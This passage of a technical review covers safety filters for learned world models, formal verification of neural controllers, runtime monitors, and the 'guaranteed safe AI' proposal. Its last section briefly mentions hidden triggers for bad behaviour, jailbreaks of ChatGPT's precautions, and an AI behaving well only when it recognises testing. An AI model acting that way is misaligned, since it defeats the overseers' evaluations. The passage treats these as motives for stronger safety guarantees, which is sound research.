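Disagreement is useful only if it rises when the model is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested whether it does in *Biased Dreams* (2026), using four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure run. They used the same family of world model as Seo and colleagues and an ensemble of five networks. They also trained a decoder to read the body's position from the code, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and simulated positions after each of 50 steps.

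The gap between model and simulator grew throughout the runs, but the disagreement among the networks stayed low in runs from familiar states. In runs from unfamiliar states, it started high and soon fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model's predictions drifting back towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree.

A single number can show the effect. Suppose the plant follows x⁺ = 1.1x, the model predicts x⁺ = 0.5x, and the training data lie near zero, so that the networks' disagreement is a tenth of the model's current state:

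| Step | Model | Plant | Gap | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the first step counts as a failure. The value function takes a minimum over time, so it would mark the whole run as unsafe even though the later steps look normal. With a threshold of 0.5, no step counts as a failure, and the filter never detects the growing gap. Seo and colleagues' design can therefore catch a sudden jump like the car's, but it could miss a drift in which every step looks normal.

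Berger and colleagues also found that the model consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Familiar situations tend to be successful ones, because much of the training data comes from a controller that is improving at its task. The evidence for the drift comes mostly from looking at two-dimensional plots of the codes, and the group calls it an observation, not a definitive finding. They did not test a safety filter.

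In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a threshold on ensemble disagreement in a problem where the model's predictions became wrong partway through a run. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

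The filter calculates disagreement from the code and the action alone, so if the car enters the zone with a code and an action that were common in training, the networks all predict the old speed. Adding more networks, or more drives without the zone, would only make them agree more closely.

A rival filter called ACoFi also failed in the zone. It compares the value function's estimate with an updated estimate one step later and becomes more cautious when the first looks too optimistic. The warning score from this comparison stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the value function had learned from the faulty model and both estimates reflected the same wrong speed. Signals like these can reveal unfamiliar inputs or inconsistent predictions, but only a new observation can expose a model that is consistently wrong on familiar inputs.

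### Correcting the filter with observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the camera for this. At each step the model has already predicted the current code ẑ, and the encoder produces a code z from the image that has just arrived. The distance between them is the observed error:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter then works as follows:

1. Add e to a list of recent errors and calculate a radius q that new errors should seldom exceed.
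2. Predict the next code for the proposed action.
3. Search all codes within q of that prediction for the one with the lowest value.
4. Allow the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

Suppose the predicted code has a value of 0.5, the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. The plain filter would allow the action, but this filter switches to the fallback policy. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the two filters behave almost alike.

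The radius comes from an adaptive form of conformal prediction. Cao and Bansal aimed for a miss, meaning an error larger than the radius, in 20 percent of steps. After each miss, the program lowers its allowed miss rate by 4 percentage points, which widens the radius. After each step without a miss, it raises the rate by 1 point. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. A fixed upper limit stops the radius from growing so large that the search finds codes with no physical meaning.

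Cao and Bansal compared four filters on a real arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They tested each filter under three conditions, and for each combination they replayed 20 runs that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded, for a total of 480 runs. A failed run counted as rescued if the filter kept the tomato from landing outside the bin.

| Condition | Plain filter and ACoFi | Ensemble filter | Filter with observed error |
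|---|---|---|---|
| Runs like the training data | Many rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| A sudden, forceful throw | Few rescues | Many rescues | Many rescues |
| Camera images delayed by two-thirds of a second | Far fewer rescues | Far fewer rescues | Many rescues |

When images were delayed, the new filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the other filters. The ensemble handled the forceful throw because that action was unfamiliar. With delayed images, its networks' outputs still agreed, probably because a delayed image looks like an ordinary one.

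The ensemble filter had a different problem in a simulated task, where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing, this filter had the fewest failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than it had before the disturbance, but it completed more than the other filters did.

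Cao and Bansal write that their method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". It can become more cautious only after a prediction was wrong. In the slippery zone, the first errors appeared several steps before the obstacle, which left time to turn. If the first error comes with the push that topples the tower, the warning is too late. The encoder also receives the model's prediction along with the image, so the new code may be biased towards the prediction, making the observed error too small.

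They do prove a theorem, but it concerns the radius and not the robot's safety. For a new run of T steps that resembles the calibration runs, it limits the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the tomato experiment, the limit is

0.20 + 0.25 + 17/T

and it holds with a probability of at least 75 percent. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, the limit is 62 percent of steps. The filter's success on the robot is therefore much better evidence for it than the theorem is.

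### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

A filter can also account for bad outcomes before any error appears. The plain filter judges an action by its average predicted outcome, so it may accept one that usually works but occasionally fails. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, trained a second program to choose the most harmful next code that is still plausible. A code counts as plausible if it is close to the model's prediction and the ensemble does not flag it as unfamiliar. The value function is then trained to judge safety under these harmful choices.

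Seo and Bajcsy tested the new filter on a simulated arm that had to slide one block onto another while friction and weight varied from run to run. Without a filter, 54 percent of 2,000 runs failed. The plain filter made no difference, and the new one reduced failures to 19 percent. When they removed the check for unfamiliar codes, the opponent could generate impossible accidents, and the filter became so cautious that no run succeeded. On a real arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the new filter cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

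The opponent can choose only among outcomes that the world model has learned to represent. It would help with an egg that sometimes sticks if the training data included eggs that stuck, but not with a car that suddenly moves 1.5 times as fast, unless the model already gave that speed some probability.

### Codes that leave out the hazard

All these filters depend on what information the encoder keeps. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, a temperature an ordinary camera cannot measure. A filter that also received infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that received only ordinary camera images failed to lift it in 17 of 20. Its fallback policy usually left the pan on the hotplate,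 because the model had not learned that lifting the pan makes it safer.

Accuracy understated this problem because most of the images showed safe states, so a classifier could score well by labeling nearly every image "safe". A simple classifier correctly identified whether the wax was too hot in 87 percent of images when it used codes from the ordinary camera, and in 97 percent when it used codes from infrared. Kim and colleagues also estimated that the ordinary camera's images removed 22 percent of the uncertainty about safety, while infrared images removed 80 percent.

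Another model was trained to predict both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. This filter acted earlier than the infrared filter and at more varied temperatures, so it had learned that lifting helps but could not infer how hot the wax was.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 percent. Kim and colleagues used past spills to set a stricter threshold for each model, and then tested both:

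| | Poured when the bottle was full | Poured when the bottle was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch sensor | 14% | 60% |

Both filters now stopped most spills. The camera-only filter did so by refusing almost all pouring, including the harmless kind.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure how conservative such a filter is. If a safe state and an unsafe state have the same code, any filter that uses only the code and the proposed action must treat that action the same way in both states. Real codes are rarely identical, so Mootz and colleagues sort similar pairs of codes and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

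Suppose 60 of 100 safe examples are in cells with no unsafe examples, and 40 are in mixed cells, which contain both kinds. The overlap is 40 percent. To refuse every unsafe example, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all the mixed cells, including those 40 safe examples. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe examples that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every unsafe one. A classifier that reads the full code can do better by separating examples within a cell, but it cannot separate states with identical codes.

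The group compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that changed position between runs. The first encoder came from a world model trained only for planning, the second from a world model that also learned to predict hazards, and the third was a separate network trained only on safety labels. The group set each filter to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions.

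| Encoder | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| Planning and hazards together | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

The planning encoder received images that showed the block, but its codes did not record the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It still met its overall target of 2 percent because most hazards involved the walls, which it handled well.

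No signal calculated from these codes could have given a warning, because the value function, the ensemble and the search for a worst outcome all receive the same numbers wherever the block stands. Cao and Bansal's observed error also compares codes, so it would probably stay small until the ball hit the block. The separate encoder solved the problem because the block was visible in the images. It could not have helped with the opaque bottle, where the images lacked the necessary information too.

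According to earlier results summarised by Mootz and colleagues, a proof based on codes applies to the physical system only if it includes two extra margins. One covers the error of the dynamics model, and the other covers how much two states with the same code can differ in safety. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only camera images does not have.

Without a filter, a planner steered the ball to the goal in 72 percent of the runs in which the goal was reachable. This fell to 39 percent when the filter used the planning encoder and stayed at 72 percent when it used the separate safety encoder. The separate encoder also reduced collisions with the block from 11 to 1 percent of all runs and collisions with walls from 37 to 6 percent. However, Mootz and colleagues had set the 2 percent limit using random actions. A planner heading for a goal proposes different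 actions, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for them.

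## The assumptions between a model proof and a physical safety claim

An error bound is only one of the conditions that a physical safety claim depends on. To get from "this controller is safe in the model" to "this machine is safe", an engineer needs ten assumptions to hold:

| Assumption | What can support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound for the arithmetic the computer runs | A proof that allows for rounding | The computer adds numbers in a different order |
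| The deployed controller is the verified one | A verified compiler, or a check on every action | Someone retrains or compresses the network after the proof |
| The proof covers the time between steps | Analysis in continuous time | An arm passes through an obstacle between two safe positions |
| The model's error stays within its bound | Equations, or measurements plus a limit on how fast the error can change | The plant jumps between two sampled states |
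| The loop stays where the bound applies | A reachable set that allows for the error | A push moves the plant into states nobody sampled |
| The sensors report the true state | Calibration, and tests in the place of use | A shiny wall reflects a laser beam away |
| Actuators and timing match the model | Measured delays and stopping distances | A command takes effect late |
| The plant has not changed | Monitoring and repeated measurements | The brakes wear |
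| Starting states and disturbances stay within their limits | A check before each start, and rules about when to operate | The wind is stronger than the designers allowed for |
| The specification captures the harm | Review by people who know the hazards | A robot avoids walls but knocks over a glass |

If one assumption fails, the machine may still be safe, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

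The error bound holds only within a certain region, and the proof relies on the bound to show that the plant stays there. If the plant leaves the region even once, the proof no longer applies to any later step.

### Arithmetic and deployed code

Theorems about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits. On a computer that kept three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and adding another 0.4 would leave it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 would round to 101. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

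In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs under exact arithmetic and still miss outputs that the computer produces. They tested eight verifiers on image classifiers that they had altered to behave differently under different arithmetic. Changing only the numerical precision could cut a classifier's accuracy from 98.1 to 0.1 percent. Every verifier missed the altered behaviour in at least two of the four tests.

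These networks were deliberate attacks, and rounding would rarely change an ordinary network's output so much. Rounding matters most for an ordinary network when a proof succeeds by a narrow margin, as both of Zhou and colleagues' proofs did. An engineer who uses a network from an untrusted source has more reason to worry. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect a practical one to need strong assumptions about the computer, for example that it always performs the same operations in the same order.

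Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem in *VeriPhy* by verifying a small program that supervises the controller. The controller can be any unverified program, including a neural network. The supervisor checks each action and substitutes a safe fallback if the action breaks a rule derived from the proof. It stores every quantity as an interval between two whole numbers and rounds outwards, so the interval always contains the exact value. If the intervals are too wide to settle whether an action is allowed, the supervisor uses the fallback.

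A verified compiler then turns the program into machine code, so the proof extends to the code that runs on the robot. An engineer still has to trust some unverified software, including about 12,000 lines at the core of two proof-checking programs, an arithmetic solver, and whatever prevents the controller from overwriting the supervising program's memory.

### The time between steps

A proof in discrete time covers the state at each step but not between steps. The taxiing aircraft moves 5 metres between decisions if it steers once a second.

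ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analysed steering that changes continuously, because their proof failed when the steps were very short. For each cell, they replaced the controller with a linear formula plus a margin for its error. They then followed the equations of motion through the whole time interval and checked that the aircraft never left the area where the formula applied. This method classified 84 percent of the cells as safe.

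The margins came from sampled states, so the group checked them with network verifiers. The checks were inconclusive for about 80 percent of the cells, and in a few others they found errors about 5 percent larger than the margin. Widening every margin by 10 percent reduced the safe share only to 83 percent, but most checks were still inconclusive. The result is promising but not yet a proof. Real controllers also steer at discrete times that are not perfectly evenly spaced, and the group leaves irregular timing to future work.

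### Verified controllers that hit the wall

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified controllers for a small racing car and then drove it. The car had to follow a corridor and turn right at a corner. Its only sensor was a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and a neural network turned 21 of these distances into a steering angle.

The group wrote both parts of the model by hand. They used standard equations for the car's motion, with constants fitted to measurements, and trigonometry for the distance from the car to the wall along each beam. The specification required a car starting within a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the corridor to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. The verifier also covered the time between steering decisions, during which the car could move 24 centimetres.

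The group trained 12 controllers with the learning algorithms DDPG and TD3, a later version of DDPG. The verifier proved seven of them safe and produced no result for the other five. Each controller then drove the real car ten times in a corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the same corridor without the covers. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

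| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 4 unverified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 1 unverified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs in the ordinary corridor. When a surface reflects a beam away, the lidar reading shows no obstacle in that direction. The model had no term for reflections, so the proof did not account for them. Lidar faults caused crashes even when the group covered surfaces in the corridor, because some reflections remained.

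To test this explanation, the group removed five beams near the corner in the simulator. The controller that had crashed ten times was safe in 24 percent of these simulated runs, while two of the TD3 controllers were safe in 75 and 83 percent. Although the group could reproduce the fault, it was unable to train a controller that handled it reliably.

In the covered corridor, Ivanov and colleagues found that the verified controllers were safe in 91 percent of runs and the unverified ones in 90 percent. These figures give little support to their claim that the verification result was strongly correlated with safe driving there. The runs show that the model described the car fairly well, but not that a proof helped to identify the better controllers. In the ordinary corridor, the choice of learning algorithm mattered much more than the proof.

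A learned lidar model could have had the same fault if it had been trained only on data from the covered corridor, because that data would have included few examples of reflections.

Other researchers treat the sensor as a separate condition. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the rest of the system and calculates the weakest requirement on the perception network's outputs that keeps the system safe. The paper describes formally checking the network against this requirement as infeasible because nobody has an adequate mathematical model of the sensor and its surroundings, so the method monitors the network's outputs during operation. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from recorded runs, uses it to prove a guarantee, and checks the guarantee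 against a deployment environment. A check like this in the ordinary corridor would probably have exposed the racing car's problem.

### Checking the model during operation

A program can check whether a machine has behaved like its model so far, although an engineer cannot prove in advance that it always will. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates such checks automatically from a verified model, together with a proof that the checks are correct.

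Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose it can hold 10 litres and now contains 9.5. The controller sets the flow at least once a second, and the flow can be at most 1 litre per second. Three monitors protect the tank:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. The flow can be at most (10 − 9.5)/1 = 0.5 litres per second, so the monitor would replace a command of 0.8 with a safe one.
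- The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited difference between the model and the plant. If the true flow can differ from the command by 0.1, a command of 0.5 could bring the tank to 10.1 litres. The monitor therefore allows at most 0.4.
- The *model monitor* compares each new measurement with the model. After one second at 0.4, the tank should contain between 9.8 and 10 litres. A reading of 9.6 means that the model no longer fits, perhaps because of a leak.

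An alarm that waited for the level to pass 10 litres would come too late, because the tank would already be overflowing.

Monitoring can also detect wear. Suppose the scalar plant's coefficient is 1.13 when new, so the proof with an error bound of 0.05 succeeds. Wear then raises the coefficient to 1.2. A monitor compares each new state with the model's prediction of 0.95x and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.05. With the worn plant they differ by 0.1|x|, so there is no alarm while |x| is at most 0.5. From x = 0.4, the state grows by 5 percent a step, and the alarm comes at step 6, when x is about 0.54, still far below the limit of 1.5.

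The fallback has to work on the worn plant too. A stronger fallback controller, u = −0.5x, would bring the plant with coefficient 1.2 back towards zero. If the coefficient had jumped to 1.6, the same controller would give x⁺ = 1.1x, and the deviation would keep growing. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the plant's departure from the model stays within a known limit. They write that without such a limit "safety guarantees are impossible".

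For a neural network, an engineer may be able to replace the controller monitor with a proof. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) take the monitor's formula and verify that the network's output satisfies it in every relevant state. In their cruise-control example, the formula specifies which accelerations are safe at each distance from the car in front and each relative speed. The formula comes from a proof that covers unlimited time, so the network is safe for a drive of any length. The theorem depends on the equations of motion, so the engineer would still need the model monitor.

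Bohrer and colleagues tested their version of these monitors on a small wheeled robot. The robot may keep driving only if it is at least as far from an obstacle as it could travel at top speed before the next decision. With a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and up to 0.22 seconds between decisions, this distance is 5.5 centimetres. In the model, the robot stops instantly, but the real one needed about 2.5 centimetres, so the group built that margin into the distance measurement. In the test, the fallback engaged about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away from it.

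This test shows how an engineer can handle timing and braking by measuring the delay and the stopping distance, including both in the rule, and checking the delay in every cycle. If the robot's surroundings depart from the model, the program raises an alarm and returns control to the user's own software, with no guarantee of safety. The guarantee also requires correct sensor readings and working brakes.

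A monitor that receives false readings can fail together with the controller. If a lidar beam showed a wall a tenth of a second ago and now shows open space, a model monitor would probably detect the change. But if the beam has missed the wall from the start, the readings may be consistent with a longer corridor, and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

### Starting states, other people and missing hazards

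Assumptions about the starting state are among the easier ones to check. Bohrer and colleagues' program tests the initial measurements before it lets the robot move. Assumptions about disturbances are harder to check because disturbances include other people's actions. In the group's simulations, the monitor detected when an obstacle moving towards the robot broke the model's assumptions, and the fallback kept the robot safe, but no proof covers every such obstacle.

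Writing a proof can reveal that a specification is wrong. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) modeled a car from a published highway case study and proved that the model avoids collisions in a single lane for unlimited time, even when its reaction time and braking force vary. When they applied the result to a neural-network controller, they found that the case study's written specification and its simulator were inconsistent. They tried to correct this and found many counterexamples, which pointed to further problems in the simulator.

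They could find this mistake because two descriptions of the same task disagreed. If the specification and the simulator had both omitted motorcycles, for example, the proof could have succeeded without anyone noticing the omission. The best protection is probably to ask people who have seen relevant accidents, and to record near misses once the machine is in use.

### A robot with no collisions in 18 runs

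*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) combines verification with a run-time check on a wheeled indoor robot. A large AI model converts the user's instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units uses these numbers and lidar distances to choose the robot's action.

Only the small network has to be verified. The safety rules forbid certain actions at certain lidar readings. A verifier searches for regions of the input domain where the network obeys these rules for every possible list of numbers from the large model. In those regions, the network obeys the rules even if the large model misunderstands an instruction. For the physical robot, the verifier certified 77.1 percent of the input domain. Outside the certified part, a *shield* checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

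| | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 27.8% |

The group reports 18 runs, so 27.8 percent means 5 collisions. If the shield made no difference, all five would occur in the unshielded runs only about 2 percent of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the shield helped.

Eighteen runs without a collision are much weaker evidence that collisions are rare. If each run had a collision probability p, the probability of 18 runs without a collision would be (1 − p)¹⁸, which equals 5 percent when p is about 0.153. At 95 percent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a collision in about 15 percent of runs.

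The certificate is also statistical. The verifier samples points in each region, and the group set it so that, with 97.6 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of the certified volume breaks the rules. A robot does not visit all of that volume equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps with a violation is at most

0.005 × 0.771 × D

where D is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the domain, relative to visiting every part equally. If D is 1, the limit is 0.4 percent of steps. If the robot spends its time in a few typical situations and D is 20, the limit is 7.7 percent. With many lidar distances as inputs, D could be far higher, and the limit would then be useless.

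The certificate covers the network's choices and involves no model of the plant. Whether obeying the rules prevents collisions depends on the robot's stopping distance and on how other objects move. The group says the guarantee carries over to the robot "as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated". Calibration may not be enough, because a calibrated lidar can still miss a wall that reflects its beam away. The network and the shield would both receive the wrong distance, and the certificate would still be correct for that input. The group also notes that some safety requirements, such as not placing a glass near the edge of a table, cannot be expressed in terms of lidar readings.

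### Adding up the chances of failure

If several assumptions each have a known chance of failing, the engineer can add these chances to limit the risk that at least one fails:

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

This is called the *union bound*, and it holds even if the failures are related. Suppose an error bound estimated from data is wrong with probability at most 2 percent, a conformal bound on the camera's error fails with probability at most 5 percent, and a run starts outside the permitted region with probability at most 1 percent. All three assumptions then hold with probability at least 92 percent. If the failures were independent, this lower bound would rise only to 92.2 percent.

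The sum of the failure probabilities can grow quickly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between a simulator and a mathematical model separately for each state variable. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the failure probabilities allowed in two parts of the calculation. If both are 0.5 percent and there are six variables, the bound on the whole state can fail with probability up to 6 percent.

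The terms of such a sum can also mean different things. If an error bound estimated once, like Knuth and colleagues', is wrong, it is wrong for every run, while the camera bound might fail in about five runs out of 100. The 8 percent in the first example limits the chance of losing the guarantee. The accident rate may be much lower, because a failed assumption does not always lead to an accident.

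Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, write out the assumptions behind a proof, build a monitor for each one that estimates the probability that it holds while the system is running, and combine the estimates. In tests with a car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimate predicted safety failures better than any single monitor.

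One way to combine the estimated probabilities of the assumptions is to multiply them, which treats the assumptions as independent. If three assumptions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, this gives a 73 percent chance that all three hold. If one cause, such as fog, breaks all three at once, the true probability could be as high as 90 percent. If they always fail at different times, it is 70 percent, the lower limit given by the union bound.

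Several assumptions are usually not assigned a probability. The calculations above do not cover whether a technician installed the verified version of the controller, whether the brakes will wear before the next inspection, or whether the specification omits a hazard. Conformal prediction also does not give the probability that new runs will resemble the calibration runs. An engineer could use maintenance records to estimate the probability of brake wear, but could hardly estimate the probability of a hazard that nobody has thought of. If the engineer leaves such an assumption out of the sum, the result is correct only if the assumption holds.

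The table below compares how different groups handled these assumptions. "Secured" means that a proof, a statistical bound or a run-time check covers the assumption, and "tested" means that only experiments support it. The last column lists the most important gaps.

| Case | Secured | Tested | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues: two networks in a loop | None | None | All ten assumptions |
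| Kushner and colleagues: sign-constrained glucose network | The direction of insulin's effect | Average accuracy on patients' records | The size of insulin's effect; confounding |
| Abate and colleagues: neural abstractions | The network's error relative to the equations; the time between steps | None | The equations' error relative to the machine; sensors and actuators |
| Zhou and colleagues: unknown plants | The time between steps, if the error bound holds | The Lyapunov functions, on the true equations | The samples behind the error bound; sensors and actuators |
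| Katz and colleagues, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues: taxiing aircraft | None completely | Generated images against simulator images; some of the checks between steps | A real camera and aircraft |
| Geng and colleagues: car with blurred images | Sensor error, with 95 percent probability in similar runs | The sensor bounds, in new simulated runs | Changes after calibration; a physical car |
| Seo and colleagues, Cao and Bansal: robot arms with learned filters | None | The whole system, in a few physical tasks | A bound on the model's error; other tasks |
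| Ivanov and colleagues: racing car | The time between steps | The car and its lidar, in 240 runs, where the lidar assumption failed | Lidar faults; wear; other corridors |
| Bohrer and colleagues: wheeled robot | Arithmetic; deployed code; timing and fit to the model, through run-time checks | Braking, on one robot | Sensor faults; safety after the model stops fitting |
| Corsi and colleagues: robot with a shield | The small network's choices on 77.1 percent of inputs, statistically | Collisions, in 18 shielded runs | Lidar faults; stopping distance; hazards that lidar cannot show |

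## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a world model

Some AI researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems far more capable than a steering network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of methods for producing them. Its authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Alessandro Abate, who helped develop neural abstractions. A *guaranteed safe AI* system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows, with evidence others can audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

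The guarantee can be a proof that the AI always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Under the definition, the world model should also cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The verifier cannot check whether the world model meets these requirements.

How much the world model has to contain depends on the specification. If an AI screens orders for synthetic DNA, a verifier could prove that it rejects every sequence on a fixed list without any model of the world. To prove that the AI rejects every sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, the verifier would need a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. For an AI that translates programs between programming languages, the world model can be much smaller, describing which inputs the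 program may receive and what an attacker can do.

### Why tests are not enough for them

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that tests alone cannot show that it meets them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour, and testers would have practically no chance of finding it. A capable AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

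Conditions can also change after testing, sometimes because of the AI itself. For example, other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

The group compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers had a better theory, fewer than 0.4 percent failed per decade. The group also expects political benefits, because a regulator could challenge the assumptions in a written world model and countries that distrust each other could check the same proof.

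### Levels for each component

The group ranks approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are the levels for world models:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned program that generates causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
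| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

The causal models at levels 2 and 3 represent which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so they can predict the results of an action. Dutta and colleagues' plant network and the video models that judge robots would be at level 1. Abate and colleagues' networks are sound abstractions of a set of equations, but level 4 would also require a proof that the equations follow from physical laws. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to learn from data.

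Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few limited properties, and at level 7 the specification covers everything that people might want in any situation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, and they think strong guarantees need at least level 8. The lower levels are tests and automated searches for failures. Level 8 adds a known limit on how much of the state space a search has missed, level 9 provides a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 provides a proof short enough for people to read.

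A high level for one component does not make up for a low level for another. The verifier in Dutta and colleagues' proof would reach level 9, but the world model would still be at level 1.

### Averages and worst cases

Learned models can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its own uncertainty. Where data justify probabilities (*Bayesian* uncertainty), the model should assign them to the competing hypotheses and update them with new data. Where nobody can justify a probability (*Knightian* uncertainty), it should list the possibilities, and the verifier should check the specification for each one. The group suggests the second approach for human behaviour, which is hard to model both accurately and understandably.

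The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set contains only one distribution, the model is an ordinary probabilistic model.

For example, suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes to send more current through a line. Harm means that the line fails and causes a blackout. Engineers have three candidate models of the line, which began with equal probabilities. The data so far have changed these probabilities as follows:

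| Model | Probability that the model is right | Probability of harm in the model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| C | 5% | 8% | 0.40% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.72% |

The average probability of harm is 0.72 percent. If the safety rule allows actions with a risk of up to 1 percent, an AI that uses the average may go ahead. The worst-case bound is much higher:

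P(harm) ≤ max{0.1%, 1%, 8%} = 8%

This bound holds whichever of the three models is right, regardless of their probabilities. An AI using it would refuse the action, even though the risk is within the limit under models with a combined probability of 95 percent.

### When the true system is not in the set

Suppose the real line has a corroded joint that overheats only under heavy current, and the true probability of harm is 30 percent. None of the three models includes the joint, so both the average and the worst-case estimates of that probability are too low.

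Collecting more data can widen the gap. Suppose that under ordinary current the real line sets off a heat alarm on 1 percent of days, while models A, B and C predict 1, 2 and 5 percent. After another 1,000 days, ten of them with alarms, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model A to 98.4 percent and lowers that of B to 1.6 percent and that of C to almost zero. The average probability of harm falls to 0.11 percent, but the true probability is still 30 percent. This happens because the data favor model A for its predictions under ordinary current and contain no information about heavy current.

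Dalrymple and colleagues describe a simple way to allow for a wrong model. If the AI is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, they put the probability of safety in the real world at no less than

(1 − ε)ⁿ

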